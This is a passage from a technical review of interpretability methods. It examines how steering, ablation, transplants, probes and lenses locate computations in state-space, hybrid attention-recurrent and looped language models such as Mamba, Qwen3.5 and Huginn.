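Resemblance to the model's own writes poorly predicted which entries would work. In one head, Young found that entries that clearly resembled the writes they replaced beat deletion at 91.4 per cent of positions and the rest did so at 89.0 per cent, a difference that could be chance. In Mamba-2, the entries hardly resembled the writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.06, but still beat deletion at 88.1 per cent of positions. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the typical resemblance was stronger than in Mamba-2, but substitution performed no better than chance at the head Young tested. Beating deletion is also a modest standard, because a substitute can improve on an empty slot without carrying the same information as the original.

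### What successful steering shows about location

Researchers often support a claim about location by editing the site and showing that behaviour changes as expected. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue this way about Mamba in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They looked for a layer that limits the model's performance and chose layer 20 of the 24 in mamba-130m, because a measure of how widely a layer's computation spreads over its parameters peaked there. They then multiplied selected activations in that layer by two or five. When they applied the same procedure to other models, performance rose by an average of 8.27 per cent over seven models and six benchmarks, which they take as evidence that the bottleneck is real.

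The site is less specific than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Of the 768 directions examined in layer 20, 668 passed the first screening and 590 were amplified, more than three quarters of the total.

The paper's own comparison of layers, on an instruction-following benchmark, only weakly supports choosing layer 20. Mamba's accuracy was 72.5 per cent both without steering and with steering at layer 20. Steering at layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 lowered it to between 59 and 69 per cent. Amplification at layer 20 therefore avoided the losses seen at neighbouring layers, but it did not improve accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper reports its largest gain on this same benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any gain here. The comparison also used the same steering strength at every layer, so other layers might have done better with strengths tuned to them.

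Work on transformers shows how much the choice of edit can matter. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by using a probe to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads and then steering them. With the method's standard edit, those heads worked far better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads could each match the effect of fine-tuning the whole model, and the probe had rated none of the five highly.

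The standard edit had favoured the selected heads because the same activation statistics determined both which heads to steer and how to steer them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had warned that a successful edit does not show whether the edited site was necessary or whether another site would have worked better. The same doubt applies to recurrent models, since fact edits in Mamba-2.8b succeeded in three different weight matrices.

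Steering shows that a site can influence a behaviour. Such influence is easy to achieve in a recurrent model, because a change to one layer's activations enters the state of that layer or of layers above it and can affect every later token. To support the claim about layer 20, Sunku Mohan and colleagues would need to tune the edit separately for each layer and show that steering the other layers still worked less well.

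## Hybrid models in which one layer prepares what another retrieves

When a hybrid model repeats an exact detail from its prompt, the attention layers fetch the detail, but in several hybrids the recurrent layers determine which detail is fetched. Researchers usually credit the attention layers, and an experiment that only removes layers can miss the recurrent layers' role.

### The view that retrieval belongs to attention

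In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. They asked three hybrid models, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, to find it. While each model generated its answer, they zeroed the output of some attention heads and kept those that focused most sharply on a few tokens. When they zeroed every head, retrieval fell to 0 per cent in all three models. Repeating the text and the question, a technique designed to help recurrent models, did not restore it.

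Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with about 15 per cent of its attention heads. With just those heads, it lost six points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 42 points without any attention. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, with no contribution from the recurrent layers.

Other experiments support this. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), disabling nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B cut its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Its score on questions that test knowledge stayed at about 70 per cent. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts, but that recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention.

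Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, discarded either the attention cache or the recurrent state while leaving the layers unchanged, and then asked a question. When looking up items in a dictionary or list, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy with only the cache, but got none right with only the recurrent state.

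Instructions to answer in a particular language showed the opposite pattern. With only the recurrent state, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy at following these instructions, compared with about 1 per cent with only the cache. A model told to answer in French could still identify French as the requested language when it had only the cache, but it gave that answer in English.

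Discarding a memory puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested by the context that supplied the recurrent state.

This is good evidence that the attention cache stores the pairs. But the swap took place before the question, and both kinds of layer then processed the question normally. The recurrent layers could therefore still determine what to retrieve, even in the condition that kept only the attention cache.

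### What removing each kind of layer shows

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of layer in Qwen3.5 by removing each in turn. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) did the same in two models with fewer than a billion parameters.

| Study and model | Measure | Attention removed | Recurrent part removed |
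|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | Rise in loss, retrieval questions | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | Rise in loss, language modelling | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Borobia and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Perplexity multiplied by | 82 | 35,200 |
| Borobia and colleagues, Falcon-H1-0.5B | Perplexity multiplied by | 3.2 | 53 |

Removing attention harms retrieval more than removing the recurrent layers does, but the reverse is true for predicting ordinary text. The size of this second effect is harder to interpret because Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers, so removing the recurrent ones takes out three quarters of the network. In this model, Borobia and colleagues also removed the MLP in each recurrent layer.

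In the random controls, removing 18 layers gave an average score of 0.199 over five benchmarks, almost the same as the 0.202 from removing the 18 recurrent layers, and raised perplexity even more. Among the samples that removed six random layers, the one that included layer 0 had a perplexity of 204,370. The others averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the six attention layers. Some of the damage that seems to come from removing recurrent layers as a class may therefore come from removing layer 0, the first of them.

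An ablation of this kind shows that a trained model depends on a component for a task. It does not show what the component computes, how well a model trained without it would do, or whether one kind of layer does the task alone. If a recurrent layer prepares a query that an attention layer uses, both are necessary, and removing the attention layer reduces retrieval to zero however much the recurrent layer contributed.

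Zeng and colleagues removed only the first recurrent layer and left all the attention layers in place, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0.05 or less in every model they tested this way. If we applied Michalak and Abreu's reasoning to this result, we would conclude that retrieval happens exclusively in a recurrent layer.

Lee and colleagues also ran a less disruptive test, which kept every layer active but let only one kind carry information from a text to the question about it. Qwen3.5-4B normally answered 30.2 per cent of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 20.2 per cent when only attention could carry the information and to 5.1 per cent when only the recurrent state could. Attention alone preserved 63 per cent of the model's normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text, and 46 per cent when it did not. In this test, too, the recurrent layers could still process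 the question itself.

*Retrievit* (2026) advises against treating the two kinds of layer as separate parts. In its synthetic tests, hybrids needed less training data than pure transformers or pure state-space models to learn to retrieve short sequences. This suggests that the layers cooperate but does not show what each one does.

### Truncation finds the layer that reads the answer

Zeng and colleagues used the dictionary task described earlier to look for the recurrent layers' contribution. Each prompt has eight pairs and ends with the start of an answer, such as "The value of mango is", so the next token should be the value. They wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats. The results below are for the main format unless otherwise noted.

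They first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each of its 32 layers in turn (numbered from 0) and passed the residual stream at that point to the output layer. A truncated model rarely ranks the answer above every other word, so they checked only whether the answer had the highest logit among the eight dictionary values. They rescaled the score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the full model's accuracy.

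The model's retrieval score stayed at 0 when only layers up to 18 were kept, then jumped to 0.67 when layer 19, a softmax-attention layer called the reader, was also kept. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose gradually. With 24 layers, the model had 94 per cent of its full retrieval score but only 47 per cent of its full knowledge score.

The jump at layer 19 shows where the value first becomes readable, but earlier layers may have helped compute it, because truncation leaves them all intact.

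### Removing and transplanting the block before the reader

The three linear-attention layers immediately before the reader, 16 to 18, form the fifth block. As described earlier, Zeng and colleagues zeroed what this block's token mixers added at every position, leaving the MLPs alone, and accuracy did not fall.

Two other measurements showed that the block did matter. Layer 19's attention from the final token to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the logit gap between the right value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6.

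In the transplant that redirected 99 per cent of answers, the two prompts had the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about banana and one about ginger. When the ginger prompt received the block's output from the banana prompt, layer 19 attended to banana's entry. The success rates in the other two formats were 97 and 98 per cent.

No other block had this effect. Transplanting the same block's output at the dictionary's positions instead of at the final token did not produce it either. Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to 18 the Address block because its output specifies which entry to look up.

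Zeng and colleagues call the first block, layers 0 to 2, the Encode block. The model could answer hardly any questions without it, yet the block does not need to move information between tokens for this task. When they replaced the whole block with a linear map applied to each token separately, retrieval accuracy stayed at 1.00, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Later layers seem to need each token's vector in the format this block produces, so removing the block is enough to make every later lookup fail.

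### How the Address block selects an entry

An attention layer finds an entry when its query matches the entry's key, so the Address block could work by changing either the query or the key. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the block, then recomputed layer 19's attention with the query from one run and the keys from the other.

Selectivity is the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. In the intact model it was 5.45, so the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. Replacing the query with the one from a run without the Address block reduced selectivity to 1.36, a ratio of about 4, and the right entry received the most attention in only about half of the prompts. Replacing the keys instead reduced it to 4.80, a ratio of about 120, and the right entry still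 received the most attention in every prompt. The Address block therefore affects selectivity mainly through the query.

Zeng and colleagues next tested where the block gets its information about which key the question named. They stopped both runs one token before the end and copied the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 from the donor run into the other run, which then processed its own last token. The answer changed to the donor's in 99 per cent of pairs.

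Two control transplants never changed the answer. One copied the states of the first block, or of the block just before the Address block. The other gave the Address block the donor's input at the last token but left the block's own state in place. If an earlier layer had put the key's name into the residual stream at the last token, and the Address block had only passed it on, this second control would have changed the answer. Its failure indicates that the information was already in the block's state.

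The experiment does not show that the state can carry the key very far. The answer begins "The value of mango is", so the key appears only a few tokens before the end, and the short convolution may still reach it. Swapping the recurrent state and the convolution's buffer separately would show how much each contributes.

Zeng and colleagues also moved whole Address blocks between models, to test the computation as well as its output. They put the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2 layers, and fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite's accuracy was 0.01 without an Address block and 0.92 with Qwen's. Replacing the block with a linear map gave only 0.24, and zeroing the Qwen block's token mixers gave 0.28, so the fitted maps do not explain the result.

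The same replacement worked less well from Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.35 when they removed the block without replacing it and 0.75 in the intact model. They measured these scores immediately after layer 19, so that later layers could not make up for a poor replacement.

### Three locations for one lookup

The tests point to three different places in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test | Location | Question it answers |
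|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Attention layer 19 | Where does the value first become readable? |
| Removal | Recurrent layers 0 to 2 | Which block can the model not do without? |
| Transplant | Recurrent layers 16 to 18, at the final token | Which block's output determines the entry? |

These results conflict only if each is taken to show where the model retrieves. Layers 16 to 18 are unnecessary for the final answer but necessary for layer 19's attention.

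Afendulev and colleagues swapped memories and identified a fourth location, the attention cache, where the model stores the pairs themselves. Their result fits with the Address block, since a model can store the dictionary in one memory and track the question in the other.

### Why single-layer tests found nothing

Zeng and colleagues would have missed the Address block in Qwen if they had transplanted one layer at a time. Each figure below is the fraction of pairs in which the model gave the donor's value, and the number in brackets is the reader's attention on the donor's entry.

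| Model | Whole block | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.99 (0.84) | 0.00 (0.03) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 (0.78) | 0.00 (0.10) |
| Granite4.0-1B | 1.00 (0.83) | 0.93 (0.70) |

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of three layers adds 2 to the attention score of the entry the question is about, and the other seven entries score 0. The correct entry then scores 6 and receives 98 per cent of the attention after the softmax. If a transplant makes one layer add its 2 to the donor's entry instead, the original entry scores 4 and the donor's scores 2. The original still gets 80 per cent of the attention and the donor's gets 11 per cent, so the answer does not change. If all three layers are transplanted, the donor's entry gets 98 per cent.

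Real layers do not combine so simply, but the measured attention in Qwen3.5-9B behaves similarly. Removing layers one at a time can also hide a computation that they share. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing any single layer in the block left accuracy at 0.90 or higher, but removing the whole block reduced it to 0.13. In Granite4.0-1B, one layer did most of the computation, so testing layer by layer would have found it.

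### Later readers that compensate or overrule

Qwen3.5-9B can answer without its Address block because attention layers 23 and 27 also read from the dictionary. The recurrent blocks between the readers carry a weaker signal about which key the question named. Normally, the later readers follow the Address block, partly because the first reader influences them. When that block is removed, the weaker signal is still enough for the later readers to find the value. Checking only the answer after an ablation therefore measures how well the rest of the model compensates, and gives little information about what the missing block normally does.

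Compensation also depends on the prompt. In the format that gives each value before its key, removing the Address block lowered accuracy to 0.76.

In Granite4.0-7B, even a transplant can appear to fail, because two attention layers retrieve from the dictionary. These are layers 25 and 35, each with its own Address block just before it. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the first block, layer 25 placed 0.80 of its attention on the donor's entry, but the answer changed in only 3 to 6 per cent of pairs because layer 35 still retrieved the original entry. Transplanting both blocks changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the format, and removing both cut accuracy to 0.06 or less.

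After the first transplant, the second reader, layer 35, used its own query as usual and overrode the result. It was not repairing damage from the transplant. Someone who checked only the answer would have concluded that the first Address block had no influence, but the attention in layer 25 showed that it did.

Larger Qwen models spread the computation over more blocks. The figures below are averages over formats, which is why the 9-billion-parameter model has 0.92 rather than 1.00 after removal.

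| Model | Address blocks | Attention layers they guide | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 27, 31, 35 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

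In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues had to transplant several together. The 27-billion-parameter model has 16 recurrent blocks, so there are 4,368 possible sets of five. Tracking where the readers attend narrows the search, because transplanting a block can shift a particular reader's attention to the donor's entry before the final answer changes.

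Size alone does not determine how well a model compensates. Removing all five Address blocks from the 27-billion-parameter model left accuracy at 1.00, while removing three from the 35-billion-parameter model cut it to 0.34. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but Zeng and colleagues did not test whether that explains the difference.

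### Keys that the model has to work out

In the dictionary task, the question includes the key, but *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions where the model must work out the key itself. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first work out "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden".

The researchers moved the residual stream at the final token from one story into another, where Alice was in a different place. They arranged the stories so that the model's answer would show what the vector contained. The model would name Alice's place in the first story if the vector carried the finished answer, her place in the second if it carried the key, and a third place if it carried only the position of a fact in the list.

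In all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, the key had its largest effect just before an attention layer. Much of that effect disappeared after the layer, as the answer's influence rose. In Nemotron-H this happened at layer 40, the last of its four attention layers, which together accounted for 95 per cent of the rise in the answer's influence. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers before the attention layer that retrieves the answer moved part of the lookup from one person to another in all four hybrids where they tried it. This supports the division of labour that Zeng and colleagues describe, on a different task and in mostly different models.

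The hybrid that Kale and colleagues call Nano has two readers, at layers 33 and 42. Between them, recurrent layer 37 supplies the key again for the second reader. This contribution was hard to see until the researchers removed the key before the first reader. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64 per cent of what remained of the lookup, while the same replacement at a comparison layer removed none.

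Kale and colleagues also found retrieval in recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which the attention-only view rules out. In seven hybrids, they edited the memory of these layers to swap the places stored for two people. In four of the hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the newly stored place by 1.3 to 2.7. These layers can therefore look up a pair in their own state without a later attention layer.

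The effect was too weak to change the ranking of the answers when the model ran normally, so attention still did most of the retrieval. The effect was also absent in three hybrids, and in Nemotron-H when the values were numbers instead of places. One of the three was RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu had also tested. Its recurrent state has no key–value structure for a query to search, so their result for that model does not apply to hybrids whose states have one.

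### Training also affects which layers retrieve

The architecture does not determine which layers prepare information and which retrieve it. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids, with two recurrent and two attention layers, to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. To measure each layer's contribution, they replaced its output at the answer with its output from a prompt containing a different digit. After training, the recurrent layers did most of the retrieval, even across the long gap.

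When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply. Their explanation is that whichever kind of layer learns first reduces the error, leaving the other kind little to learn from. Training with a larger share of long gaps favoured attention.

These models have only 3.6 million parameters and do a single task, so we can't use them to predict what a model like Qwen3.5 will learn. But they show that two models with the same layout can retrieve in different layers. A location found in one model therefore needs testing again in another, even if the two differ only in their training data.

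### Large activations just before attention layers

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in hybrids, a few entries of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest just before an attention layer. This pattern could easily be mistaken for preparation of a query. Su and colleagues call these peaks pre-attention spikes and found them in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H.

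The Address block also sits just before an attention layer, so someone searching for large activations might mistake a spike for the signal that selects an entry. But the Address block acts at the final token, while the spikes occur on attention sinks, usually the first token. In one model that Su and colleagues traced, layer 11 wrote a spike, the first token then drew attention in layer 12, and layer 12's update largely cancelled the spike.

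To test whether the spikes matter, Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest entries of the first token's vector before every attention layer in six small hybrids. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent, with relative losses of 22 to 64 per cent in individual models. Retrieval declined most. Scores fell by 88 per cent on the hardest of three tests of finding an item hidden in a long text, and by 5 per cent on a test of physical common sense.

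Su and colleagues ran controls on two of the models. Zeroing four random entries hardly changed average retrieval accuracy, but random entries are much smaller than the spikes, so they also looked for four other entries of similar size. They found none in 4,096 cases per model. The largest alternatives were typically only 7 per cent of the spikes' size in one model and 17 per cent in the other. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of removing these particular entries from that of removing such large ones.

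Part of the damage could come from normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size before it enters the attention layer. Deleting a huge entry reduces the divisor, which makes all the other entries larger. This rescaling does not explain the whole loss, because when Su and colleagues kept the original divisor, average retrieval accuracy was still only 15 per cent instead of 29 in the smaller model and 22 per cent instead of 47 in the larger one.

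The models depend on the spikes, but a spike on the first token cannot encode which entry to retrieve, because the models process tokens from left to right and the first token's vector is the same whatever question follows. A conspicuous activation can mark something the model needs without containing the information that determines its answer, as with the gate signal that identified state-sink heads in Mamba-2.

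## Models that run the same layers several times

Looped models, also called depth-recurrent models, reuse one block of layers, so identifying a site requires both a layer number and an iteration number. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number each application of a layer as a separate virtual layer. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, so it has 192 virtual layers. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, runs two opening layers once, a core of four layers a variable number of times, and two closing layers once. It has 68 virtual layers when the core runs 16 times.

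### One layer, eight events

A model that follows links from node to node might run a block of four layers eight times. If each iteration follows one link, the output of layer 4 after iteration $t$ holds the $t$-th node of the walk. The model answers with whatever that output holds after iteration 8.

A probe for the third node would succeed at layer 4 after iteration 3 and fail after the other seven iterations. Its average success rate over all eight would be 1/8, the same as for every other node's probe. A layer that weakly encoded all eight nodes at every iteration could give the same averages, so averaging hides the order of the steps.

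Patching on every pass causes a different confusion. For example, a receiver prompt leads through nodes A1 to A8, and a donor prompt with the same links but a different starting point leads through B1 to B8. The researcher overwrites layer 4's output in the receiver's run.

| Activation from the donor's run | When the patch applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 2 | After iteration 2 only | B8 |
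| Iteration 2 | After every iteration | B2 |
| The matching iteration | After every iteration | B8 |
| Iteration 8 | After every iteration | B8 |

The first patch tests whether later iterations continue the walk from the output of iteration 2. In the other three rows, the patch after iteration 8 determines the answer regardless of what happened earlier.

The case in the last row can arise by accident. Wang and Reid point out that a standard recording tool silently keeps only the activation from the final iteration. If the researcher also patches by layer name, the tool writes that activation on all eight passes. The receiver then outputs the donor's answer every time, which looks like a perfect result but doesn't show when the model computed anything.

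Patching one component on every pass can also make its effects cancel. If the MLP in layer 3 raises the logit difference by 2 on pass 2 and lowers it by 2 on pass 7, patching it on every pass may show no effect.

Huginn has two further problems, neither of which produces an error message. It starts its loop from a random state, so two runs on the same prompt differ unless the researcher fixes the random seed. If the researcher specifies the iterations with a single number, the code runs them all without tracking gradients. Wang and Reid found that every gradient through the loop is then exactly zero, so an attribution score would wrongly make the loop appear to do nothing.

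### What changes between iterations

Some properties of a layer stay the same from pass to pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) reports that in many looped models each layer of the block settles towards its own fixed point. As it does, the attention heads stabilise, and the block repeats much the same stages of processing that an ordinary transformer goes through once. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares eight looped models and also finds that heads keep their roles. Averaging a head's attention pattern over iterations may therefore lose little information, even where averaging the layer's activations loses a lot.

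The models differ in how early their predictions stop changing. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the first iteration after which the top-ranked token never changed. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens had reached that point after one iteration. For LoopUS, a converted Qwen3 model, the share was 33 per cent after one iteration and 96 per cent after two. Huginn also started at 33 per cent but took 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90 per cent.

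An early decision may still be a poor one, because this measure compares each iteration only with the model's own later output. When Olszowiec and colleagues scored how well each iteration predicted the prompt's actual next tokens, the basic Ouro models did best at iteration 3 or 4. Their developers had trained them with four iterations, and running six lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580. The final iteration is therefore not a safe default for placing a probe.

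The effect of an intervention also depends on the iteration. Wang and Reid gave Ouro-2.6B prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country, and replaced that concept's direction in the residual stream with another's. They found the directions with a Jacobian lens, a linear map built from average gradients that carries an activation from a middle layer forward to a later layer before decoding it. They ran 192 trials per condition and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new concept.

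| Iterations edited in Ouro-2.6B | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

The single edits failed for different reasons. In failed trials with an edit in iteration 2, later iterations undid the edit. The new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of iteration 2 but fell to 44 by the end of iteration 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Iteration 4 is the last, so no later iteration could undo an edit made there, but the original answer was already in first place before the edit, which was too weak to displace it.

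Ablation gave an even more misleading result. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction in iteration 2, all 42 answers stayed correct, which would normally suggest that the answers did not depend on the concept there. When they removed ten directions in the same iteration, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Later iterations could make up for the loss of one direction but not ten, just as later attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B made up for a missing Address block.

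### Two decoders for Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn works through a problem step by step inside its loop. Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and a looped model might take such steps without writing them. The researchers asked Huginn 2,000 questions like "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and instructed it, with four worked examples, to give only the final answer. It answered 19 per cent correctly.

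They decoded the output of every layer application in two ways. Besides the logit lens they used a coda lens, which first sends the intermediate vector $s$ through Huginn's own two closing layers, written here as $C$. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, the two are

$$z_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{Norm}(s)\,W_U, \qquad z_{\text{coda}} = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s))\bigr)\,W_U.$$

In normal use, the closing layers receive only the output of the core's fourth layer after the last iteration. The coda lens should therefore work best on the fourth layer, and Lu and colleagues found that it did. The logit lens worked well on the other three core layers but failed on the fourth. The tokens below come from the top five in their examples.

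| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Over 100 questions, the rank of Huginn's eventual answer jumped up and down once per iteration with both lenses, but in opposite directions. Someone using only the logit lens could conclude that Huginn loses the arithmetic information at the fourth layer and recovers it at the next. With the coda lens, the same vectors suggest that only the fourth layer handles numbers.

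To test whether Huginn computes the intermediate result before the answer, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2*3+1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They tracked the rank of both digits over 16 iterations, applying the logit lens to the third core layer and the coda lens to the fourth. If Huginn computed the steps in turn, 6 should approach the top rank before 7. Instead, both digits rose quickly in the first few iterations, with the final answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth iteration the order reversed in most examples, and they could not explain why.

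### What the lenses imply about hidden reasoning

Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a chain of thought inside Huginn, but say their results do not rule one out. They are right to be cautious, because the rank test could miss a chain. It reads one layer per iteration, so it cannot show the order of two steps within the same iteration. Its baseline was the word "the", which is never a plausible answer. Any digit may rise in rank once a number becomes a likely answer, and only a comparison with an unrelated digit could separate that rise from real arithmetic.

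The choice of decoder also remains unsettled. Wang and Reid found that, on chat prompts, the probability the logit lens gives to the next token peaks at the fourth core layer in each iteration. Lu and colleagues had found the lens least useful at that layer. The two papers use different prompts and measures, but neither explains the disagreement.

Wang and Reid's first results with their own lens were misleading. In Huginn, the lens works only for activations within about two iterations of the layer it maps to. They first used lenses that mapped to four points in the loop, and concepts seemed to accumulate over the iterations, but only because the later activations were closer to a target. When they fitted a lens for the end of every iteration, the trend became a plateau.

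Even if a concept can be read from the loop's state at every iteration, the state may not be storing it. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration. Partway through the loop, Wang and Reid replaced that input with the encoding of a different prompt, without changing the loop's state. The answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came after 12 of 16 iterations. Huginn keeps recomputing its intermediate results from the prompt and retains them for only about two iterations. For the same reason, corrupting the state at the start of the loop is a poor test in models that receive the prompt at every iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times as large as the starting state, and the outputs hardly changed. Noise only four times as large as the starting state made Ouro and LoopUS, which receive the prompt just once, produce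 broken or unrelated text.

Only an intervention can show whether Huginn uses an intermediate result that a lens can read. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in two-step questions, Huginn's answer changed to match in only 5 of 90 trials. But Huginn answered only 25 of the 90 correctly without intervention, so the low figure may reflect a weak model more than the absence of intermediate steps.

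Test accuracy is firmer evidence of how much the loop achieves, because it does not depend on any lens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Lu and colleagues found that Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 iterations to 4.9 per cent with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps, it scored 24.9 per cent under strict marking. Whatever the loop does, it is a poor substitute for writing the steps down.

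### A task with a known answer at every step

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which every intermediate result is known. A prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, such as 3 to 11 and 11 to 6, then gives a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The model has to name the node reached after that many hops. They trained small transformers from scratch and computed the loss only from the final layer, so training never directly rewarded a model for making an intermediate node readable.

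The main looped model runs four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters. The ordinary transformer it was compared with has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none. At 0.0003, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs. The ordinary model can therefore represent a solution, but it learns the task less easily than the looped model.

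For each hop, the researchers trained a separate linear probe after every layer application, at the token just before the answer. They called a hop decodable once the probe's selectivity reached 0.5. These results are from one run of each model on four-hop questions.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 8th application | 11th | 15th | 16th |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

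Both runs answered correctly, but the looped model computed the hops over iterations 2 to 4, while the ordinary model computed them all in its last layers. The 11th and 15th layer applications both use layer 3 of the shared block, in iterations 3 and 4, so a tool that recorded only "layer 3" would merge hop 2 with hop 3, as in the worked example.

Counting iterations does not give the number of reasoning steps, because a single iteration can cover several steps. On questions with eight hops, a model with 16 iterations of two layers took about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and had finished by iteration 12. A model with four iterations of eight layers completed several hops in one iteration.

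A failed probe also does not show that a step is missing. In the third run with 16 iterations, the nodes at hops 2 to 7 never became decodable, yet the model answered 99 per cent of the eight-hop questions correctly. It may have stored those nodes in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, or found the answer in another way.

### Where probe, lens and patch agree

Sesodia and colleagues next stopped the loop early and passed the state to the model's output layer. In one run of the model with eight iterations, the output after iteration $t$ was the node of hop $t$, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. This agrees closely with the probe results. But the pattern appeared in only one run for each number of iterations. In the other runs, the output layer gave only the final answer, never the intermediate nodes.

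The two methods also differ on nodes the walk has already passed. The output layer gave those nodes a probability of at most 0.10, but probes could still recover them for about two more iterations. A researcher who uses any iteration at which the probe succeeds, instead of the first, can therefore conclude that a hop happened later than it did.

To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers patched in states from a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. After one chosen iteration, they replaced the activations at the token before the answer and at the answer's first digit, then let the loop finish. On six-hop questions, in two of the three runs shown, the model always gave the donor's answer when the patch came after iteration 2 or later. In the third, this happened only from iteration 6. In a fourth run, the model gave the donor's answer 97 per cent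 of the time after iteration 2, and in a fifth, where it had not fully learned the task, it did so 46 to 70 per cent of the time.

These patches show that the two positions come to control which walk the model completes, but they don't show when it computes each hop. After iteration 2, the state might contain the donor's second node or only its starting node, and the remaining iterations could finish the walk from either.

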